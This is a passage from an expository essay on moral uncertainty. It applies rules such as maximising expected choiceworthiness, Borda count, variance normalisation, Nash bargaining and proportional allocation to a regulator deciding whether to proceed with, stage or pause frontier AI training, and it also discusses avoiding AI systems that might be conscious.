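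She gives a similar argument about partial doubt. Bob taught his son to drive and has promised to teach his daughter, the boy's twin. After hearing some conservative speeches, he becomes 10% confident that teaching a woman to drive is gravely wrong. If he breaks his promise to be on the safe side, his daughter can reasonably resent it.

Sepielli (2017), in *How moral uncertaintism can be both true and interesting*, replies that moral doubt can matter without these implications about blame. Harman reads his later work as a claim about what is reasonable given only some of a person's beliefs, and she finds such claims true but uninteresting. She compares them to a claim about how old Nora should think the earth is if Nora ignores the scientists and considers only Tom, who says it is 6,000 years old.

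The comparison is unfair to someone who has to decide, because Nora can consult the scientists, while Bob can consult the moral truth only through his own moral beliefs and reasoning. Hedden answers in the abstract of *Does MITE Make Right?* that moral truths are accessible in principle, while some ordinary facts are not. Access in principle is little help to an official who has to decide this month on a question that philosophers have debated for centuries.

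Harman's argument still succeeds on blame. If the regulator caused a disaster, its sincere belief that future generations do not matter would be a poor defence. Bob's case also shows that a person can wrong someone by acting out of caution about a view that deserves almost no credence. Sepielli's side can partly explain this by saying that people must act on the credences their evidence supports, and the speeches gave Bob little reason for his 10% credence. Harman also rejects this reply, because Max might have learned his code from people he had good reason to trust.

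### Doubt about how to handle doubt

Someone who accepts that moral doubt matters needs a rule for acting on it, and may be unsure which rule is correct. Weatherson illustrates this regress with a woman who divides her credence between three moral theories. In the table, a score below zero means that the theory forbids the option:

| Option | Theory X (50%) | Theory Y (10%) | Theory Z (40%) | Chance it is permissible | Expected score |
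|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 0 | -20 | 60% | -8 |
| C | 0 | -30 | -10 | 50% | -7 |
| D | -1 | -5 | 0 | 40% | -1 |

The philosopher Ted Lockhart would tell the woman in Weatherson's example to choose B, the option most likely to be permissible. Sepielli's earlier work recommends D, which has the highest expected score. (Weatherson gives that score as -2, but his figures yield -1. The order of the options is the same.) Unable to decide between them, she adopts a third rule of avoiding whatever either adviser ranks last. That leaves C, which neither recommended, and she could doubt the third rule too. Option A is in fact the right one, but she believes it is horrible. Weatherson concludes that every theory must eventually hold people to a standard they might sincerely reject. He thinks that standard should be about what really matters in the world, not a technical rule for handling doubt.

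But doubt about facts leads to the same regress. The regulator faced it when choosing between maximin, minimax regret and averaging, though its doubts were factual. If the regress showed that moral doubt is irrelevant to what one should do, it would show that factual doubt is irrelevant too, and it would be permissible for Carla to use the syrup.

According to Harman, Sepielli responds that a choice can be reasonable relative to some of a person's beliefs, but that there is no further fact about whether it is reasonable relative to all of them. The woman could then reasonably follow the expected scores, even if she doubts that rule. This stops the regress but leaves open which set of beliefs she should act on.

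The economist Philip Trammell has shown that under some conditions the regress is harmless, because the higher levels of doubt converge on one answer. Suppose two rules give an option scores of 10 and 0, and you are unsure whether to give the higher score 60% of the weight or 40%. The two methods yield 6 and 4. If you are unsure in the same way how to combine those results, the next level yields 5.2 and 4.8, and the one after that 5.04 and 4.96. The gap shrinks by four-fifths each time, so the scores approach 5. This works only if every rule scores the options on a common numerical scale. Lockhart's rule depends only on whether an option is permissible, so the result does not solve the problem for the woman in Weatherson's example.

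### The angel's present

In *Normative Uncertainty and the Dependence Problem*, Podgorski presents a case in which externalism gives the wrong advice. An honest angel who knows exactly what is good leaves a box on Heloise's doorstep and tells her that something very good will happen if she opens it. She shakes the box and hears a squeal that only two rare creatures make, the azzip and the buzzip. Heloise divides her credence equally between two theories of value. On theory A, which is in fact true, releasing an azzip is worth 1 and releasing a buzzip is worth -2. On theory B, the values are reversed.

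Heloise should obviously open the box. The angel must have brought an azzip if theory A is true and a buzzip if theory B is true, so the result is worth 1 either way. But an externalist ignores her moral uncertainty and uses the true theory, A, together with her 50% credence in each creature. Opening the box then has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (-2) = -0.5, so the externalist tells her to leave it closed.

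Many theories that do count moral doubt make the same mistake, because they also use the 50% figures for both theories of value. An easy fix is for Heloise to evaluate theory A using the probabilities she would have if A were true, do the same for B, and then combine the results. An externalist could similarly calculate as if Heloise knew that theory A was true, but then she ought to bet her house that the box contains an azzip, even though her evidence gives that only a 50% chance.

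Real people are in Heloise's position whenever they trust someone else's moral judgement more than their own. Podgorski gives the example of a wise friend who spends every Saturday volunteering for the worthiest cause. Your guess about where she is on a Saturday depends on which causes you think are worthy. His argument is the best reason to let moral doubt affect decisions. The main remaining objection is Hedden's other one, that nobody can compare how much is at stake under different moral theories.

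### When disagreement is evidence of a moral mistake

If moral doubt matters, the regulator needs to know how much to have. Disagreement can be a reason to doubt a moral view, as it is with a factual one. *Applying Moral Caution in the Face of Disagreement* extends that reasoning to moral experts. If they are evenly divided, a mistake by either side would explain the disagreement equally well.

You can lose confidence in your own moral view without adopting someone else's. For example, an official who believes that future generations count for little can become less sure of this without deferring to anyone. Some philosophers object to adopting a moral belief just because another person holds it, but that objection doesn't apply to losing confidence in your own.

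Moral disagreement counts as evidence only if there is a moral truth for people to be right or wrong about. The people who disagree must also be well placed to judge, as in disputes about facts, and their opinion counts for less if, for example, they profit from the risks they call acceptable.

Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, considers AI systems that make decisions for people and distinguishes three ways of responding to a moral disagreement. When two friends disagree about whether a cinema is open, their opinions are evidence, but when one wants to ski and the other to snorkel, they need a compromise. The right response is less clear for Emma and Fred, who both want to go on holiday but disagree about whether they have a duty to give the money to charity instead.

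One response to moral doubt is to apply a moral theory anyway. Robinson struggled to find anyone who recommends simply picking a favourite theory. More careful versions look for principles that everyone already accepts, such as human rights, or that people would accept if they did not know their own place in society. These principles are useful only where there is such agreement.

The second response is to seek a compromise, for example by voting. In one project that Robinson describes, researchers asked people which characteristics should give a patient priority for a donated kidney, and combined the answers into weights for a matching algorithm. The third response is to treat the disagreement as evidence about what is right. If Emma and Fred's views make it 50% likely that they have a duty to give, and neglecting that duty would be much worse than giving unnecessarily, they should probably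 give.

The second and third responses can lead to different decisions. Suppose nine of the regulator's ten moral advisers give future generations little weight, but all nine took the view from the same teacher. They would win a vote by nine to one, but their opinions together may be little stronger as evidence than the tenth adviser's. A vote does, however, give people a say in decisions that affect them, even if they are mistaken. Robinson argues that the choice among the three responses should depend on the moral risks of each. A regulator might therefore treat disagreement as evidence when it forms its own view, and seek a compromise when it imposes a policy on others.

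### The principle of moral caution

A person with serious moral doubts may want to play safe. This idea is old. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a seventeenth-century dispute in which Jansenist theologians told people to avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong, while Jesuits were more permissive. The philosopher Jonathan Matheson defends a principle that is much less strict than the Jansenists'. It says that, once you have considered an act, you morally should not do it if two conditions hold:

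1. Given your evidence, you should either believe that the act is a serious moral wrong or suspend judgement about whether it is.
2. You know that refraining from the act is not morally wrong.

Suppose Vlad is about to crush a car at a junkyard when a friend screams that her daughter has climbed into it. Another friend is quite sure that the girl isn't there. Vlad should suspend judgement, and he knows that waiting wouldn't be wrong, so he must not crush the car. Matheson applies the same reasoning to moral controversies and concludes that eating meat is usually wrong, because experts disagree about whether it is seriously wrong, while hardly anyone thinks it is wrong to eat vegetables. The argument doesn't apply when the doubt is slight. If an act is 89% likely to be permissible, one need not suspend judgement about it.

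Weatherson objects to simpler principles of this kind, such as the principle that it is always wrong to do what might be wrong when you have a safe alternative. Anyone certain of that principle could never be merely unsure whether eating meat is wrong, because the doubt itself would make it certainly wrong. Matheson's principle avoids this contradiction because the doubt is about whether an act is a *serious* wrong, while the principle concludes only that the act is wrong. But if taking such a risk were itself a serious wrong, the contradiction would return.

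A more troubling objection is that the principle can protect prejudice. If the best-placed moral thinkers of some society were divided over whether interracial marriage was a serious wrong, the principle would forbid it, since staying single is permissible. Matheson offers two replies. The first is to accept the result and blame the state of moral thinking in that society. The second is to weaken the principle so that it applies only if refraining requires no significant moral sacrifice from the person. The weaker version is more plausible, because other people's confusion is a poor reason to give up a marriage.

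Frontier AI may well meet the first condition for moral caution, since thoughtful people disagree about whether building it is a serious wrong, but it does not meet the second. In the running example, if AI proves controllable, Pause brings 70 points less than Proceed. Some of those points could stand for patients whom new AI-designed drugs would have saved. If the regulator halts the work, those patients die, and people disagree about whether letting that happen would be a serious wrong. The regulator therefore does not *know* that refraining is innocent, so the principle does not require it to pause. Nor does the principle support Proceed, since allowing the training is not clearly innocent.

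Matheson reaches a similar conclusion about laws in general. His argument against eating meat does not support a ban, because it is also controversial whether a ban would be permissible. The principle applies more strongly to an engineer deciding whether to take a job building frontier AI, since there is usually nothing wrong with turning down a job. But some would argue that a careful engineer who stays away leaves the work to careless ones.

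### Avoiding AI that might be conscious

One proposal for avoiding harm to AI systems themselves is not to build any that might be conscious, which is meant to provide the kind of safe option that moral caution requires. If a system is *sentient*, meaning that it has experiences that feel good or bad, people could make it suffer, perhaps in a great many copies. If it is not, protecting it wastes resources that could help people or animals. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has proposed a moratorium on developing AI that might be conscious, and Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue that developers should not create systems whose consciousness is uncertain. People have to decide how to treat farm animals because the animals already exist, but developers can avoid the problem with AI by not building the system.

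McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, objects that people would also disagree about which systems the rule covers. Some are confident that today's large language models are not conscious and would let developers carry on, while others think it is uncertain and would tell them to stop. Applying the rule would therefore restart the dispute about consciousness that it was intended to avoid.

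McClelland suggests testing instead whether a system has *valenced* states, which would feel good or bad if the system were conscious. He compares this to asking whether sharks experience colour. Sharks lack the cells needed to tell colours apart, so we can answer no without knowing whether they are conscious. Similarly, if researchers could show that an AI system had no valenced states, they could rule out suffering without solving the problem of consciousness. Developers would then avoid building systems that have such states, but could still build others.

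This is an improvement, because research could gradually narrow disagreement about valence. But the line is still hard to draw. McClelland cites a 2026 study that found "functional emotions" in Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, and notes that a model might simply have learned from its training data to respond as if it had such states. The test also assumes that only sentient beings matter morally. Some philosophers think a conscious being with no good or bad feelings would matter too, and would want a wider ban.

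Avoidance might also be wrong. McClelland acknowledges that advanced AI may turn out to require valenced states, in which case following the rule would mean giving up the benefits of advanced AI. He puts the burden of proof on critics of the rule. But Matheson's second condition puts it on the rule's defenders, because it requires knowing that refraining is not wrong. That condition is easy to meet for a system built only to imitate feelings, such as a toy that seems to be in pain, but much harder to meet for a system that might discover new medicines.

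## How to weigh rival moral theories against each other

The principle of moral caution doesn't settle the regulator's choice, because people dispute whether each of the three policies is acceptable. If moral doubt should still affect the choice, the regulator needs a rule for combining the verdicts of different moral theories. Philosophers have proposed several such rules, which can lead to different policies even when the theories, scores and credences are the same.

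### Five rules and one table

Suppose the regulator divides its credence among three theories. On the *long-run theory*, the regulator should do what is best for everyone who will ever live. On the *present-people theory*, it should do what most benefits people now alive. On the *consent theory*, it must not expose anyone to a grave risk without their agreement.

| Theory | Credence | Proceed | Staged | Pause |
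|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run | 0.35 | 0 | 60 | 100 |
| Present-people | 0.40 | 100 | 80 | 0 |
| Consent | 0.25 | 0 | 40 | 100 |

The scores are invented. They measure *choiceworthiness*, which is how strong the reasons for an option are according to a given theory. They already allow for the chance that AI proves hard to control, so *p* does not appear in the sums below. On each theory, the best of the three policies scores 100 and the worst scores 0.

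The simplest rule, *My Favourite Theory*, is to follow the theory with the highest credence. Here that is the present-people theory, so the regulator would choose Proceed. *My Favourite Option* is to choose the option most likely to be right. Pause ranks first on both the long-run and consent theories, which gives it a 60% chance of being right.

*Maximising expected choiceworthiness* works like expected value, with moral theories in place of possible states of the world. The regulator multiplies each score by its credence in the theory and adds up the results:

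- Proceed: 0.35 × 0 + 0.40 × 100 + 0.25 × 0 = 40
- Staged: 0.35 × 60 + 0.40 × 80 + 0.25 × 40 = 63
- Pause: 0.35 × 100 + 0.40 × 0 + 0.25 × 100 = 60

The *Borda count* comes from voting and uses only the order of the options. For each theory, the regulator gives 2 points to the option ranked first, 1 to the second and 0 to the last, then weights the points by credence in that theory. In *variance normalisation*, the regulator divides each theory's scores by their standard deviation, a measure of how far they typically lie from their average, so that the scores are equally spread out on every theory. The regulator then calculates expected choiceworthiness as before. The standard deviation is 41.1 for both the long-run and consent theories and 43.2 for the present-people theory.

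| Rule | Proceed | Staged | Pause | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory (score on that theory) | 100 | 80 | 0 | Proceed |
| My Favourite Option (chance of being right) | 0.40 | 0 | 0.60 | Pause |
| Expected choiceworthiness | 40 | 63 | 60 | Staged |
| Borda count | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 | Pause |
| Variance normalisation | 0.93 | 1.50 | 1.46 | Staged |

### Following the favourite

Many people already live by something like My Favourite Theory. They call themselves Kantians or utilitarians and try to do what their view requires. They can follow the rule without comparing a gain on one theory with a loss on another, which is one reason Gustafsson and Torpman (2014) recommended it in *In defence of my favourite theory*.

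But the result depends on how people count theories. Suppose the regulator realises that the present-people theory comes in two versions, one of which gives extra weight to helping the worst off. The regulator assigns each version a credence of 0.20. Proceed is still the best policy on both versions, but the long-run theory, at 0.35, is now the favourite. The regulator would therefore switch to Pause despite learning nothing that counts against Proceed. One possible rule is to count two theories as the same only if they could never disagree about what to do, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person's favourite theory might then have less than 1% of their credence.

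The rule also ignores how much is at stake. Suppose you have a 49% credence that animals of some species matter morally, and you could do them massive harm for a tiny benefit to a human being. If your favourite theory gives these animals no weight, the rule requires you to harm them.

My Favourite Option avoids the problem of counting theories, because credence in both versions of the present-people theory would count toward Proceed. But it makes the mistake illustrated by Jackson's case of the three drugs. It rules out Staged because no theory ranks it first, even though no theory ranks it last.

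The rule's choice also depends on how the options are divided. Suppose the regulator could pause for one year or for three, and the long-run theory favours three years while the consent theory favours one. Neither version of Pause then has more than a 35% chance of being right, so the rule selects Proceed, which has a 40% chance. With other rankings, the rule can produce a cycle. If three equally credible theories rank three options as ABC, BCA and CAB, A is more likely to be better than B, B than C, and C than A.

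### Why Gustafsson changed his mind

Gustafsson, one of the two defenders of My Favourite Theory, later gave it up. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (2022), he still thinks that the common objections to it fail. The objection about stakes fails, in his view, because it assumes that we can compare stakes across theories. His new objection does not assume this.

Suppose an official has a credence of 0.5 in each of two moral theories. A new paper contains a strong argument for one of them, but she does not know which. Reading it will raise her credence in that theory to 0.6. She will then choose between a safe option, worth 4 according to both theories, and a bold option, worth 5 according to the theory the paper supports and 1 according to the other.

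If she follows My Favourite Theory, she will choose the bold option whichever theory the paper supports. Suppose A is true. There is a 60% chance that the paper supports A, which makes the bold option worth 5, and a 40% chance that it supports B, which makes it worth 1. The expected value of her plan is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, and it is the same if B is true. Always choosing the safe option would be worth 4 on either theory. She can therefore know before she reads the paper that her plan is worse than always choosing the safe option, according to every theory she takes seriously.

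The same thing happens whenever the paper changes her credence by less than 0.25. Her options oddly depend on what the paper argues, but Gustafsson gets the same result in a longer case without this feature. The objection also applies to My Favourite Option, the Borda count and variance normalisation over the available options. With two theories and two options, these rules can only follow the theory in which she has slightly more credence, so they all select the bold option.

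As with the money pump, the official could avoid the problem by committing to a plan in advance. Gustafsson objects that the official would then have to ignore new moral evidence and let what she decided at one time override her judgment at all later times.

Someone who maximises expected choiceworthiness avoids the problem without committing in advance, as long as the exchange rates between theories stay the same. With the official's figures, the bold option has an expected score of 3.4 after she reads the paper, so she chooses the safe one. Gustafsson concludes that maximising expected choiceworthiness may be the best approach to moral uncertainty even if the exchange rates are partly arbitrary. He leaves open one other possibility, that moral uncertainty is itself irrational, but this would not tell an uncertain official which theory to believe.

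### The exchange rate between theories

Another argument for maximising expected choiceworthiness is that it treats moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty. Makins (2025) points out in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* that we do not use one decision theory for the weather and another for elections. The rule also accounts for stakes, much as a careful driver wears a seatbelt even though a crash is unlikely.

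But in an ordinary gamble all the results are in the same unit, such as money. Nothing in the consent theory shows how 100 points on its scale compare with 100 points on the present-people theory's scale. Multiplying all the consent theory's scores by some positive number *k* leaves the order of the policies and the relative sizes of the gaps unchanged, so the new scores represent the theory just as well. The totals become:

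- Proceed: 40
- Staged: 53 + 10*k*
- Pause: 35 + 25*k*

Pause scores higher than Staged when 15*k* > 18, or *k* > 1.2. The regulator's choice therefore depends on a 20% difference in a unit that nobody knows how to set.

Makins separates two difficulties. Theories may differ so fundamentally on what makes an act choiceworthy that comparing them makes no sense. Even theories that share an account of choiceworthiness can fail to specify a scale for it, as the consent theory does. Hedden and others think the problem is unsolvable. Those who disagree have tried three main ways of setting the exchange rate between theories.

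One way to compare the theories is to start from something they both value. The long-run and present-people theories both value the welfare of people now alive, so the regulator could count a given benefit to those people as worth the same on either theory. The long-run theory's scores in the table would then probably be too small, because it also counts everyone who will live later and should have much more at stake. If its scores were ten times as large, Pause would beat Staged by 375 to 252. At more extreme ratios, one theory could determine almost every decision, even if the regulator had very low credence in it.

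Comparing theories by a unit they share can also be misleading. Total utilitarians want to increase the sum of well-being, and average utilitarians want to increase the average. Raising everyone's well-being by one unit in a world of 8 billion people adds 8 billion units to the total and one to the average. If one unit counted the same on both theories, the average view would have almost no influence. The consent theory is about what people are allowed to do to each other, so it may share no unit of value with the other two.

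A more ambitious idea is that all moral theories use one *universal scale*, just as rival estimates of a mountain's height can differ enormously but all be in metres. MacAskill and colleagues defend a view of this kind. Critics suspect that a theory's scores are only a convenient way to represent its ranking of risky options.

Gustafsson's objection applies even if the scale exists. There could be two versions of the consent theory, one with scores of 0, 40 and 100 and another with scores of 0, 80 and 200. The arguments for the theory give no reason to prefer either version. If the regulator divided its credence in the theory equally between them, *k* would in effect be 1.5 and Pause would win, but that division would be as arbitrary as the choice of an exchange rate.

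The remaining approach is statistical. It rescales the theories' scores so that some measure of their spread is the same for every theory, and then weights each theory by its credence. Ted Lockhart proposed equalising the range, the gap between the scores of the best and worst available options. The regulator's table already follows Lockhart's rule, since every theory's scores run from 0 to 100. The narrow win for Staged under expected choiceworthiness therefore depends on scaling the theories this way.

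Lockhart's rule exaggerates even trivial differences. If the three policies were almost equally good on the present-people theory, the best would still score 100 and the worst 0. Because the rule sets its scale separately for each decision, it can also value the same trade-off differently from one decision to the next. The resulting series of choices may be worse on every theory than another series the person could have chosen.

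Measures of spread also depend on which options are included. Suppose someone proposes a permanent ban on frontier AI that scores 50 on the long-run theory, -50 on the present-people theory and 90 on the consent theory. Pause scores higher than the ban on all three theories, so nobody should choose the ban. But adding it widens the present-people theory's range from 100 to 150. When the regulator rescales that range to 100, Staged's lead over Pause on that theory falls from 80 points to about 53. Pause now wins by 73.3 to 65.7, and equalising the variance over the four options also selects Pause.

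To remedy this, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) suggest in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* measuring the spread only over options that no alternative beats on every theory, which would exclude the ban. Another remedy is to measure it over all possible options, not just those available. But some theories have no best or worst possible option, because a world could always contain more happiness or more suffering. The variance may still exist in such cases, but only if each possible option is given a weight, and there is no obvious principle for choosing the weights.

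The regulator could also work backwards from its overall judgement. If officials thought hard about all three theories and judged Staged and Pause equally good, that would imply a *k* of 1.2. According to Gustafsson, a variation on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi shows that overall judgements that meet certain conditions determine a single set of exchange rates. But many different sets of judgements meet those conditions, and the officials wanted a rule because they did not know what to judge. The method is more useful as a test of consistency. If last year's decisions implied a *k* of 3 and this year's imply 0.5, the officials should be able to explain the change.

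Makins proposes replacing each theory's score for an option with how much the decision-maker would want that option if the theory were true. These new scores all measure one person's desires, so they share a scale. This suits a private person who has to balance morality against other goals, but it is less suitable for a regulator. An official might care little about consent even if a theory based on consent were true. The official would then give that theory little weight, and the people exposed to the risk could fairly object.

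### Theories that only rank or only forbid

Some moral theories do not assign scores to options. MacAskill and colleagues sort theories by how much information they provide. Some let you say that the gap between two options is twice as large as the gap between two others. Others only let you rank the options, and if a theory contains incomparable values, you may not be able to do even that. MacAskill and colleagues maximise expected choiceworthiness where the theories provide enough information and use other methods where they do not. MacAskill has proposed the Borda count for theories that only rank options.

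The Borda count avoids invented numbers, but its result also depends on the list of options. Suppose someone adds a badly run version of Staged that scores ten points less than the original on every theory. With four options, the option a theory ranks first gets 3 points, the second 2 and the third 1. Staged now ranks second on all three theories and scores 2.0, while Pause scores 1.8. The regulator would switch from Pause to Staged because someone proposed a policy that nobody should choose. Counting every possible option would not help, because there seem to be infinitely many.

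Another problem is that theories that only forbid actions may not assign them numerical values. As Makins observes, the Ten Commandments do not give keeping the Sabbath a value of 10 and coveting a neighbour's wife a value of -50. The consent theory is probably similar. Its supporters might say that imposing a grave risk without consent is wrong but refuse to say how wrong, which would leave no basis for the 40 points for Staged.

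Those 40 points put Staged ahead of Pause. If Staged violates the prohibition just as Proceed does, it should score 0 on the consent theory, and its expected choiceworthiness falls to 53, below Pause's 60. If the tests reduce the risk enough for the theory to permit Staged, it should score 100, and its expected choiceworthiness rises to 78. Staged stays ahead of Pause as long as it scores above 28 on the consent theory. The regulator should therefore ask supporters of the theory whether testing in steps makes the risk acceptable, because they are more likely to be able to answer that than to give a number.

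An absolute prohibition is harder to represent. If breaking it counts as infinitely bad, even a tiny risk of breaking it outweighs any benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an alternative, which is to cap the total value of benefits. For example, suppose saving lives can never be worth more than 100 in total, while killing an innocent person counts as -1000. No number of lives saved could then justify an act that was certain to kill an innocent person, but enough lives could justify a nearly 10% risk of killing one. However, someone has to choose the cap, and a person who had already achieved close to the maximum would refuse almost any risk of losing it.

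### A parliament of theories

Moral uncertainty also resembles a disagreement among several people who must act together. One proposal is to imagine a *moral parliament* in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the credence the decision-maker gives it, and the delegates bargain and then vote. The regulator's parliament might have 35 delegates for the long-run theory, 40 for the present-people theory and 25 for the consent theory. If they voted without bargaining, 60 of the 100 would prefer Pause to either alternative. Bargaining might change this result, but the original proposal did not specify how it would work.

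Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make the idea precise by leaving out the vote and borrowing a formula from the mathematician John Nash. Each theory has one representative. A *fallback* determines what each theory gets if the representatives fail to agree, and a theory's gain from an option is the amount by which the option's score exceeds its fallback score. The representatives consider only options that leave no theory worse off than the fallback. From these, they choose the option with the largest product:

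(gain₁)^credence₁ × (gain₂)^credence₂ × (gain₃)^credence₃

Suppose that the fallback is worth 0 to every theory and that the representatives must choose one policy outright. For Staged, the product is 60^0.35 × 80^0.40 × 40^0.25, or about 61. Proceed brings no gain on the long-run or consent theories, and Pause brings none on the present-people theory, so both have a product of 0 and Staged wins. The regulator doesn't need an exchange rate between the theories, because multiplying the consent theory's scores by 1.2, or by a million, would multiply every product by the same factor and leave the choice unchanged.

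It does need a fallback, and the result depends heavily on which one it uses:

| Fallback | Long-run | Present-people | Consent | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worst score on each theory | 0 | 0 | 0 | Staged |
| Companies keep building unless the regulator acts | 0 | 100 | 0 | Proceed |
| Nobody may train unless the regulator agrees | 100 | 0 | 100 | Pause |
| A lottery between each theory's favourite policies | 60 | 40 | 60 | None |

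If companies may keep building until the regulator acts, the present-people representative already has the best possible result and will refuse any change. If the law forbids training without permission, the other two representatives will refuse any policy except Pause. If the fallback is the lottery, the chance that a theory determines the policy equals the credence in that theory, so Proceed has a 40% chance and Pause has a 60% chance. Every policy is then worse than the lottery according to at least one theory.

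Real negotiators have a fallback, which is what happens if they fail to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge that moral theories may not have one, since the bargaining is only a metaphor. They suggest choosing a fallback that makes the whole method give satisfactory results, which leaves the regulator with as much discretion over the fallback as it had over exchange rates.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also allow the representatives to agree on lotteries. With the fallback at 0, the best lottery gives Staged about an 80% chance and Pause about 20%. An official would struggle to defend choosing national policy by lottery. Bargaining with lotteries is also still open to Gustafsson's objection. If the official with the new paper used each theory's worst outcome as the fallback, she would choose the bold option with 60% probability, and her plan would be worth 3.64 instead of 4 on either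 theory.

Another difficulty is how to group decisions. Suppose Jenny can kill one person or let two die, and she can give $1 million to homeless people or to work that reduces the risk of human extinction. She divides her credence equally between total utilitarianism, on which the donation matters far more, and common-sense morality, on which the killing does. If she bargains over both decisions together, the obvious deal is to let the two die and give the money to reduce extinction risk, which follows each theory on the decision that matters more under it. If she takes the decisions one at a time, no such trade is possible, and under the formula she tosses a coin for each.

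Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, reply that people should bargain over everything they can decide now. That works for Jenny, who can easily consider four combinations. It is less clear how a regulator would do this when it sets licences, budgets and inspections over several years through different departments.

Bargaining also hedges against moral error but not against bad luck. James wants to divide his donations between poverty and animal welfare because he does not know which matters more. If each theory's score rises in proportion to the money its cause receives, Nash's formula rates an even split and a coin toss for the whole amount as equally good, since both give each theory the same expected score. Few people who want to split their donations would be equally happy with the coin toss.

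In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness. Kaczmarek and colleagues report that the published version found bargaining neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

### Dividing resources by credence

Money, unlike a yes-or-no decision, can be divided among theories. If the regulator had £100 million for grants, it could spend £35 million on the projects that are best under the long-run theory, £40 million on those best under the present-people theory, and £25 million on those best under the consent theory. Kaczmarek and colleagues call this *Proportionality* and find it intuitive. They note that Open Philanthropy already does something similar, dividing grants among several "worldviews" that differ on moral and factual questions.

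Maximising expected choiceworthiness rarely leads to such a division. Suppose a donor has a credence of 0.6 in a theory on which each dollar does five times as much good when it pays for deworming children as when it pays for soup kitchens. She has a credence of 0.4 in a theory with the opposite ratio. If she spends *d*% of her money on deworming, and the two theories' units are comparable, the expected score is:

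0.6 × (100 + 4*d*) + 0.4 × (500 - 4*d*) = 260 + 0.8*d*

Total expected choiceworthiness rises with every dollar that goes to deworming, so maximizing it means giving deworming all the money. A supporter of this rule can accept that result when each extra dollar does as much good as the last. If returns fall as spending grows, dividing the money may be best under this rule too.

Splitting money between moral theories can be wasteful. Suppose Jane is torn between total utilitarianism, on which creating happy people is good, and anti-natalism, on which creating people is wrong. If she gives half her savings to a fertility charity and half to a contraception charity, the two gifts cancel out. On both theories, malaria nets are a good use of money, though not the best one. Kaczmarek and colleagues therefore imagine that each theory has a representative who owns a share of the money and can make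 deals. Jane's two representatives would agree to spend everything on nets.

Ownership also provides a natural fallback, in which each representative spends their own share as they like. This is less arbitrary than choosing a fallback for its results. But a theory's share still depends only on its credence, so the regulator would give the consent theory a quarter of the money even if that theory had few implications for how to spend it.

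For choices that can't be divided, Kaczmarek and colleagues give each theory's representative a lottery ticket whose chance of winning equals the credence in that theory. The winner chooses the option, but the representatives can make deals before the draw. In the regulator's case, without a deal, the draw has an expected score of 60 on the long-run theory, 40 on the present-people theory and 60 on the consent theory. The consent representative would reject a deal to choose Staged outright, because Staged scores only 40 on that theory. But all three would gain from a deal that gave Staged a 60% chance and Pause a 40% chance, which would raise their expected scores to 76, 48 and 64.

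Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether anyone should act on such a draw when the options include killing someone. They offer another version in which the decision-maker chooses the option most likely to win after the deals. The regulator would then choose Staged. But this breaks the deal, because the consent theory gets 40, which is less than the 64 its representative agreed to and the 60 it would have had with no deal.

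A report from the Happier Lives Institute describes a related theory that includes a method for moral theories that only rank options. Each representative first names their favourite acceptable option, then gradually adds lower-ranked ones until everybody has named the same option. If all three policies are better than the fallback, the regulator's representatives begin with Proceed or Pause and agree on Staged. The method doesn't need scores or exchange rates, but credence affects the result only through the fallback. With the same fallback, Staged would win even if the regulator were 98% confident in the present-people theory.

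### Choosing a rule and testing the answer

The best rule depends on the decision and on what the theories provide. For budgets, it makes sense to divide resources among the theories, with deals to prevent waste. For a single policy, maximising expected choiceworthiness is the best starting point, because it takes stakes into account and avoids Gustafsson's objection. The regulator should state its exchange rates between theories as assumptions and try several. If a theory only ranks or forbids options, the regulator should try every score that the theory's supporters could accept. Bargaining can help the regulator search for compromises, but it should not use the current legal default as the fallback without a separate argument for that default.

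With the original table, Staged leads Pause by only 3 points. Changing one assumption at a time shows how secure that lead is:

| Assumption | Staged stays ahead of Pause if |
|---|---|
| Multiplier on the long-run theory's scores | it is below 1.21 |
| Multiplier on the present-people theory's scores | it is above 0.91 |
| Multiplier on the consent theory's scores | it is below 1.2 |
| Score for Staged on the consent theory | it is above 28 |
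| Credence moved from present-people to long-run | it is below 2.5 percentage points |
| Credence moved from present-people to consent | it is below 2.1 percentage points |

Nobody can measure their credence in a moral theory to within two percentage points, so the regulator should treat Staged and Pause as practically tied. The case against Proceed is much stronger. Proceed would have the highest expected choiceworthiness only if the credence in the present-people theory were above about 72%, with the other two credences kept in the same ratio, or if that theory's scores were almost four times as large.

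Because the scores are so close, the regulator may gain more from improving a policy than from refining its credences. Suppose it gave the people exposed to the risk a real say before each step, and this raised Staged's score on the consent theory from 40 to 60. Staged's lead over Pause would grow from 3 points to 8. The change would also partly answer critics who say that officials cannot justify a public decision by adding up their own moral credences. The regulator should then repeat the checks with the revised policy and, as with the regret rule, with a few options added or removed.

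## When a small chance of an enormous loss should decide

Expected value and expected choiceworthiness both depend on the stakes. If the stakes have no upper limit, an outcome that almost certainly won't happen, or a theory that is almost certainly false, can determine the decision.

*Fanaticism* is the thesis that even a tiny chance should decide a choice if the stakes are large enough. If it is true, then for any sure good, however large, and any probability above zero, however small, there is some finite good so large that a chance of it at that probability is better than the sure good. Likewise, any given loss is better to accept for certain than a tiny risk of some much larger loss. Fanaticism differs from maximin, which ignores probabilities altogether.

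When *p* is one in a million, Proceed clearly has the highest expected value under the regulator's original payoffs. But if the loss under Proceed were more than 200 million points instead of 1000, and the loss under Staged were a quarter of that, Pause would have the highest expected value.

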